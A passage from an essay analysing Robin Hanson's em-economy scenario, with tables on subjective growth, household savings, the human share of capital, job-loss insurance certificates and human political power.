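This growth would not seem hurried to a fast em. The next table shows how long one doubling would feel to an em running at a thousand times human speed, and how fast an em would have to run for growth to feel as it does to people today.

| Output doubles every | Subjective time at 1,000 times human speed | Speed at which a doubling feels like 15 years |
|---|---|---|
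| 18 months | 1,500 years | 10 times |
| 1 month | 83 years | 180 times |
| 1 week | 19 years | 780 times |

Hanson rounds the 83 years to a century and concludes that ems would find their world more stable than we find ours. Even if output doubled every week, a fast em would experience slightly slower growth than people do now.

This calm partly results from how Hanson chose the speed. He expects an em's career to last about a century of its own time, after which its mind is too inflexible to compete with younger copies. Much slower ems would see their jobs change before their careers ended, while much faster ones would have trouble meeting others across a city because signals would take too long to arrive. His best guess at the compromise is a thousand times human speed.

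Ems who work with human customers would run at about human speed, so they would feel as rushed as people do. Retired ems could save money by running at 1% of their working speed. If that were ten times human speed, an economy that doubled every month would seem to them to double every ten months. People can't speed up. While a person slept for eight hours, a fast em would live through 11 months, long enough to negotiate a contract, break it and settle the dispute.

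### Living on wages or on savings

Most people now live on wages. In Hanson's growth model, wages rise a great deal for a long time before they fall, so rising pay would not show that a worker was safe. Wages may end up too low to keep a human alive, because an em can survive on less.

People who own land or machine businesses would do far better. In IEEE Spectrum, Hanson predicts that their wealth would grow about as fast as the economy, and that a small part of it would be enough to live on comfortably. The article gives no figures for individual families.

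Suppose a household spends $50,000 a year, has lost all its wages, and earns a return on its savings equal to the economy's growth rate. It can live on them indefinitely if they exceed

yearly spending / yearly return

That comes to about $1.1 million at today's growth rate, $108,000 if output doubles every 18 months, and $6,000 if it doubles every month.

| Savings at the start | Output doubles every 18 months | Output doubles every month |
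|---|---|---|
| None | No income | No income |
| $2,000 | Gone in 15 days | Gone in 18 days |
| $20,000 | Gone in 5 months | $57 million after a year |
| $200,000 | $254,000 after a year | $795 million after a year |

Faster growth makes the household with $20,000 rich but does almost nothing for the one with $2,000. Hanson warns that people who own little besides their ability to work would run out of money and starve unless they had arranged insurance or some form of sharing beforehand. He says past societies sometimes made such arrangements and sometimes didn't, and he expects future societies to vary in the same way.

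The fortunes in the table also depend on stable prices for what the household buys. If $20,000 of its spending is rent, and rents rise as fast as output, any amount of savings eventually runs out. The household that would have had $57 million after a year of monthly doubling is broke after ten months. Hanson expects rents in em cities to be too high for most humans, but it's less clear what would happen elsewhere. A commenter on his blog, Overcoming Bias, argued that owners of land and other natural resources would take nearly all income once labour and machines were cheap. Another replied that people who no longer had to live near their jobs could spread out over land that is now hardly worth using. Both could be right if ems wanted some places much more than others. A family that owned its home would be safer than one that rented, unless the property tax rose with the value of the land.

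Wages might also fall slowly enough for people to prepare. Suppose they halve every two years, as computer prices do in Hanson's 18-month model. A household with a $50,000 wage and no savings could cut its spending to $28,500 at once, invest the rest, and keep spending that much indefinitely. If it waited two years to start saving, it could spend only half as much. The slower forecast therefore gives an ordinary family time to become owners, provided the family sees what is happening and has access to the same investments as everyone else. If the economy doubled every month, the family would have almost no time to save.

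Some human wages could recover if customers insisted on human workers. In Hanson's 27-month variant, wages rise with the economy again. If the human share of output dropped from 25% to 5% all at once, wages would fall to a fifth of their old level and take a little over five years to recover. The recovery depends on wealthy buyers wanting enough human service to employ everyone who needs work.

Everyone else would depend on transfers. Paying $20,000 a year to each of the world's 8 billion people would take about 1.4 times today's world product. A 10% tax on world output could cover that after output had doubled 3.8 times. That would take nearly six years if output doubled every 18 months, and less than four months if it doubled monthly. Rapid growth would soon make these payments affordable, but people without savings would need to eat in the meantime, and the taxable wealth may be in another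 country.

### Would people keep their share?

Hanson's hopeful conclusion about human incomes holds only if people keep a constant share of all capital, and his growth model doesn't explain why they would.

If people own everything at first, and their capital grows at a fraction k of the economy's growth rate, then after n doublings they own

2^(−(1−k)n)

of the total. The table applies this to 12 doublings, which take one year at the monthly rate or 18 years at Hanson's slower one.

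| Growth of human capital, relative to the economy | Human share after 12 doublings | Human capital, as a multiple of the start |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 4,096 |
| 99% | 92% | 3,800 |
| 90% | 44% | 1,800 |
| 50% | 1.6% | 64 |

To keep a constant share of the economy, people need their wealth to grow almost exactly as fast as the economy does, but they can fall far behind and still get much richer. In the last row, they are 64 times as rich as before but own almost none of the new economy.

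In a monthly economy, spending would barely reduce people's share, since owners with the preferences Hanson assumes would spend only 0.2% of their returns. Poor investing is a bigger threat. An em fund manager could do a year's study of a company between a person's breakfast and dinner, and the best opportunities would be gone before most people heard of them. People could hire ems to invest for them, but would have to trust them to pass on the full return. Ems' own savings would also reduce people's share. Near-subsistence wages would leave each em little to save, but there would be very many ems, and a few might accumulate fortunes over their long lives.

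Taxes could reduce the human share even faster, because a fast em government would count years in its own time. Suppose it took 1% of all human-owned wealth in each of those years, a rate that would look moderate to its legislators. It would collect the tax about a thousand times in one calendar year. Even with wealth doubling every month before tax, people would finish the year with only 18% of what they started with, in an economy 4,096 times as large. They could lose this much without the outright seizure that Caplan fears.

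People might not be able to vote such a tax down. Hanson thinks one vote per em would work badly, since anyone could make more voters by copying. Weighting votes by speed seems feasible to him, and under that rule 8 million ems running at a thousand times human speed would have as many votes as all 8 billion people. He also expects less democracy in general.

The human share is therefore safest where ems have their own reasons to protect slow owners. They may well have one, because ems who retire to slower speeds would also live off old investments in a world run by faster minds. A rule that let working ems rob slow humans would threaten the workers' own retirement. But Hanson acknowledges that em retirees might have to worry about whether their retirement homes kept their promises, since they would be too slow to watch closely. Humans would also be too slow to watch closely whether promises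 to them were kept.

### Insurance against losing every job

Hanson has long argued that workers should insure themselves before the change begins. His plan, described in the Overcoming Bias post *robots took most jobs insurance*, needs no insurance company. He wrote it with AI in mind, but it would work equally well for ems.

Someone defines the event, for example that the fraction of people in the labour force falls from above 35% to below 10% in under ten years, before a set date. A dealer then buys shares in global stock, bond and property funds and splits each share into two certificates. One becomes the full share if the event happens by that date, and the other if it doesn't. The pair is always worth one share, so the dealer takes no risk.

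If a share costs $100 and the certificate that pays after mass job loss costs $5, a worker gets $100 worth of cover, at today's prices, for $5. An investor who doubts the event will happen buys the other certificate for $95 and makes a small profit if it doesn't. Workers could buy certificates gradually and switch to ones with later dates as each deadline approached. If the event began to look likely, the workers' certificates would gain value, and people who lost their jobs early could sell them to pay their bills.

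Hanson wants workers to hold global funds because the gains might go to a few regions. A city that planned to support its unemployed by taxing its own rich residents could find that the new wealth was elsewhere.

Hanson puts the cost of insuring a $30,000 wage against a 1% yearly risk at about $300 a year. That buys a payout equal to one year's wages, but the jobs would be gone for good. To provide $30,000 every year, the payout would have to be about $650,000 at today's growth rate (a yearly premium of $6,500), $65,000 if output doubled every 18 months ($650), and $3,600 if it doubled every month ($36). Hanson's estimate is therefore reasonable if job loss comes with very fast growth and the payout is invested in that growth. Otherwise it is far too low. A commenter on Overcoming Bias arrived at a payout of $10 million per person, which few workers could afford to insure.

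The plan would also warn workers, because the certificate's price would rise as the event came closer. Hanson treats the $5 price as a sign that investors see a 5% chance of the event, but the price implies a chance of only about 0.5% if investors expect shares to be worth ten times as much after the event as they would be without it.

Timing is a more serious difficulty. Labour force figures usually come out once a month, so in the fastest scenarios the economy could double or more before a statistician confirmed that the certificates should pay. Workers could sell their certificates earlier, but only if markets were working normally. Hanson also says that regulations may prevent selling such certificates to workers, and that he has yet to persuade anyone worried about AI to pursue the idea.

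In the comments, one reader asked why anybody would honour the certificates if the owners of the machines took over the government. One reply was that owners of capital generally want property rights enforced, and that relying on voters' goodness to save you from starvation is riskier. This is a fair answer as long as humans and ems live under the same property law, but not if ems write separate rules for humans.

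Governments, rather than markets, could provide insurance. Litan's *A detailed, affordable plan for transition insurance in the AI era* offers a costed scheme to protect workers from disruption by AI. Public insurance would reach people who can't afford certificates or don't think to buy them, but each country's ability to pay claims would depend on its tax base.

### Familiar minds and shared laws

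Hanson hopes ems would treat people decently mainly because they would be much like people. In *When Simulations Replace Reality*, Horgan asked him where a machine's desires would come from. Hanson answered that ems inherit theirs from the "spaghetti code" that evolution gave humans, and so want mostly the same range of things. They would understand gratitude, friendship and bargains, and would have reason to be grateful for their human origins. Hanson expects them to look on people with nostalgia, though without much respect.

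Human motives make ems easier to predict than an unfamiliar kind of mind, but they are a limited comfort because they have also produced conquest and slavery. How kind ems would be depends on their situation. Hanson thinks that if large parts of the world tried to stop ems from existing, those that survived might feel resentment instead of gratitude.

He relies more on shared institutions. He says workers today could kill retirees and take their property but don't, partly because that would threaten laws and contracts that the workers also need. In IEEE Spectrum, he argues that robots well integrated into the economy would be unlikely to exterminate us, because wars take place mostly between separate nations and ethnic groups. Tall and short people, who trade with, befriend and marry one another, never fight as groups.

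Hanson's own scenario, however, separates the two populations, which is a reason for concern under his argument about war. Most ems live in their own cities, run so fast that a conversation with a person would be unbearably slow, and earn their living mainly from one another. They would share banks and courts with people at first, but few would have human friends or spouses. The separation would probably matter less in the 18-month economy, where the two groups would have years to build connections before ems produced nearly everything.

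Caplan is more optimistic than Hanson about people's status, even though he doubts that their property would be safe. In the exchange on *Caplan on Age of Em*, he objects to calling people "marginalized" when they would be "fabulously wealthy and ultimately in charge". He says robots would dominate us no more than ordinary employees dominate shareholders. Hanson agrees that people could own most of the em world for a while and so decide how its spare resources were used.

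Shareholders stay in charge because they can replace managers who ignore them. If shareholders met once a year, managers running at a thousand times human speed would experience a thousand years between meetings. The shareholders could appoint em auditors, but would then have to check the auditors. People could keep receiving income from their shares long after they had lost most of their say in how the companies were run.

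### Losing a say

In an essay introduced by The Volokh Conspiracy's *The Politics of Jobless Prosperity* (2026), the political economist Andy Hall argues that workers have usually gained a share of new wealth by demanding it, so AI companies can't settle a new social contract in advance with generous proposals. He predicts that voters shut out of a booming economy would be furious and might stop the boom from arriving. He guesses that a real backlash would begin if unemployment rose by two percentage points and the public clearly blamed AI.

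Ems could shorten the time between that signal and the loss of most jobs. If machines went from doing a quarter of job types to three-quarters in two to four years, as in Hanson's model, they would take over another 2% of all job types every month or two. Displaced workers might find other jobs for a while, which would delay the rise in unemployment and the backlash. By the time voters were angry enough to act, strikes might no longer hurt employers. People would still have their votes, their property and control of the police and army, but these would give them more power before ems take over the work than after. This is a reason to settle the terms early, although Hall warns that nobody yet knows whether AI will cause large job losses.

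Money might not make up for everything people lost. In *David Autor on the Scars That Money Can’t Heal*, Mounk interviews Autor, a labour economist who studied how a surge in imports from China affected American workers. Autor says the research taught him how scarring rapid change can be when it takes away career jobs or the industry a place depends on. An em economy would do this to nearly every career at once. Losing a job might feel less shameful because everyone would be in the same situation, but there would be no thriving town to move to. Retirement might suit some people very well, particularly those who disliked their work and had savings.

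An economy that doubled every 18 months could thus be gentle for people who owned something and had time to adjust, and harsh for those who had neither. If it doubled every month, even comfortable owners could only watch as faster minds made every important decision within a day. The owners might still eat well, live where they liked and see their accounts grow.

Hanson tells his audiences to worry more about not knowing what comes after the em era than about whether ems would leave human retirees in peace. If the era lasted two years, a person who was 40 when it began and lived to 80 would spend 38 years in the economy that followed, which Hanson doesn't try to describe.
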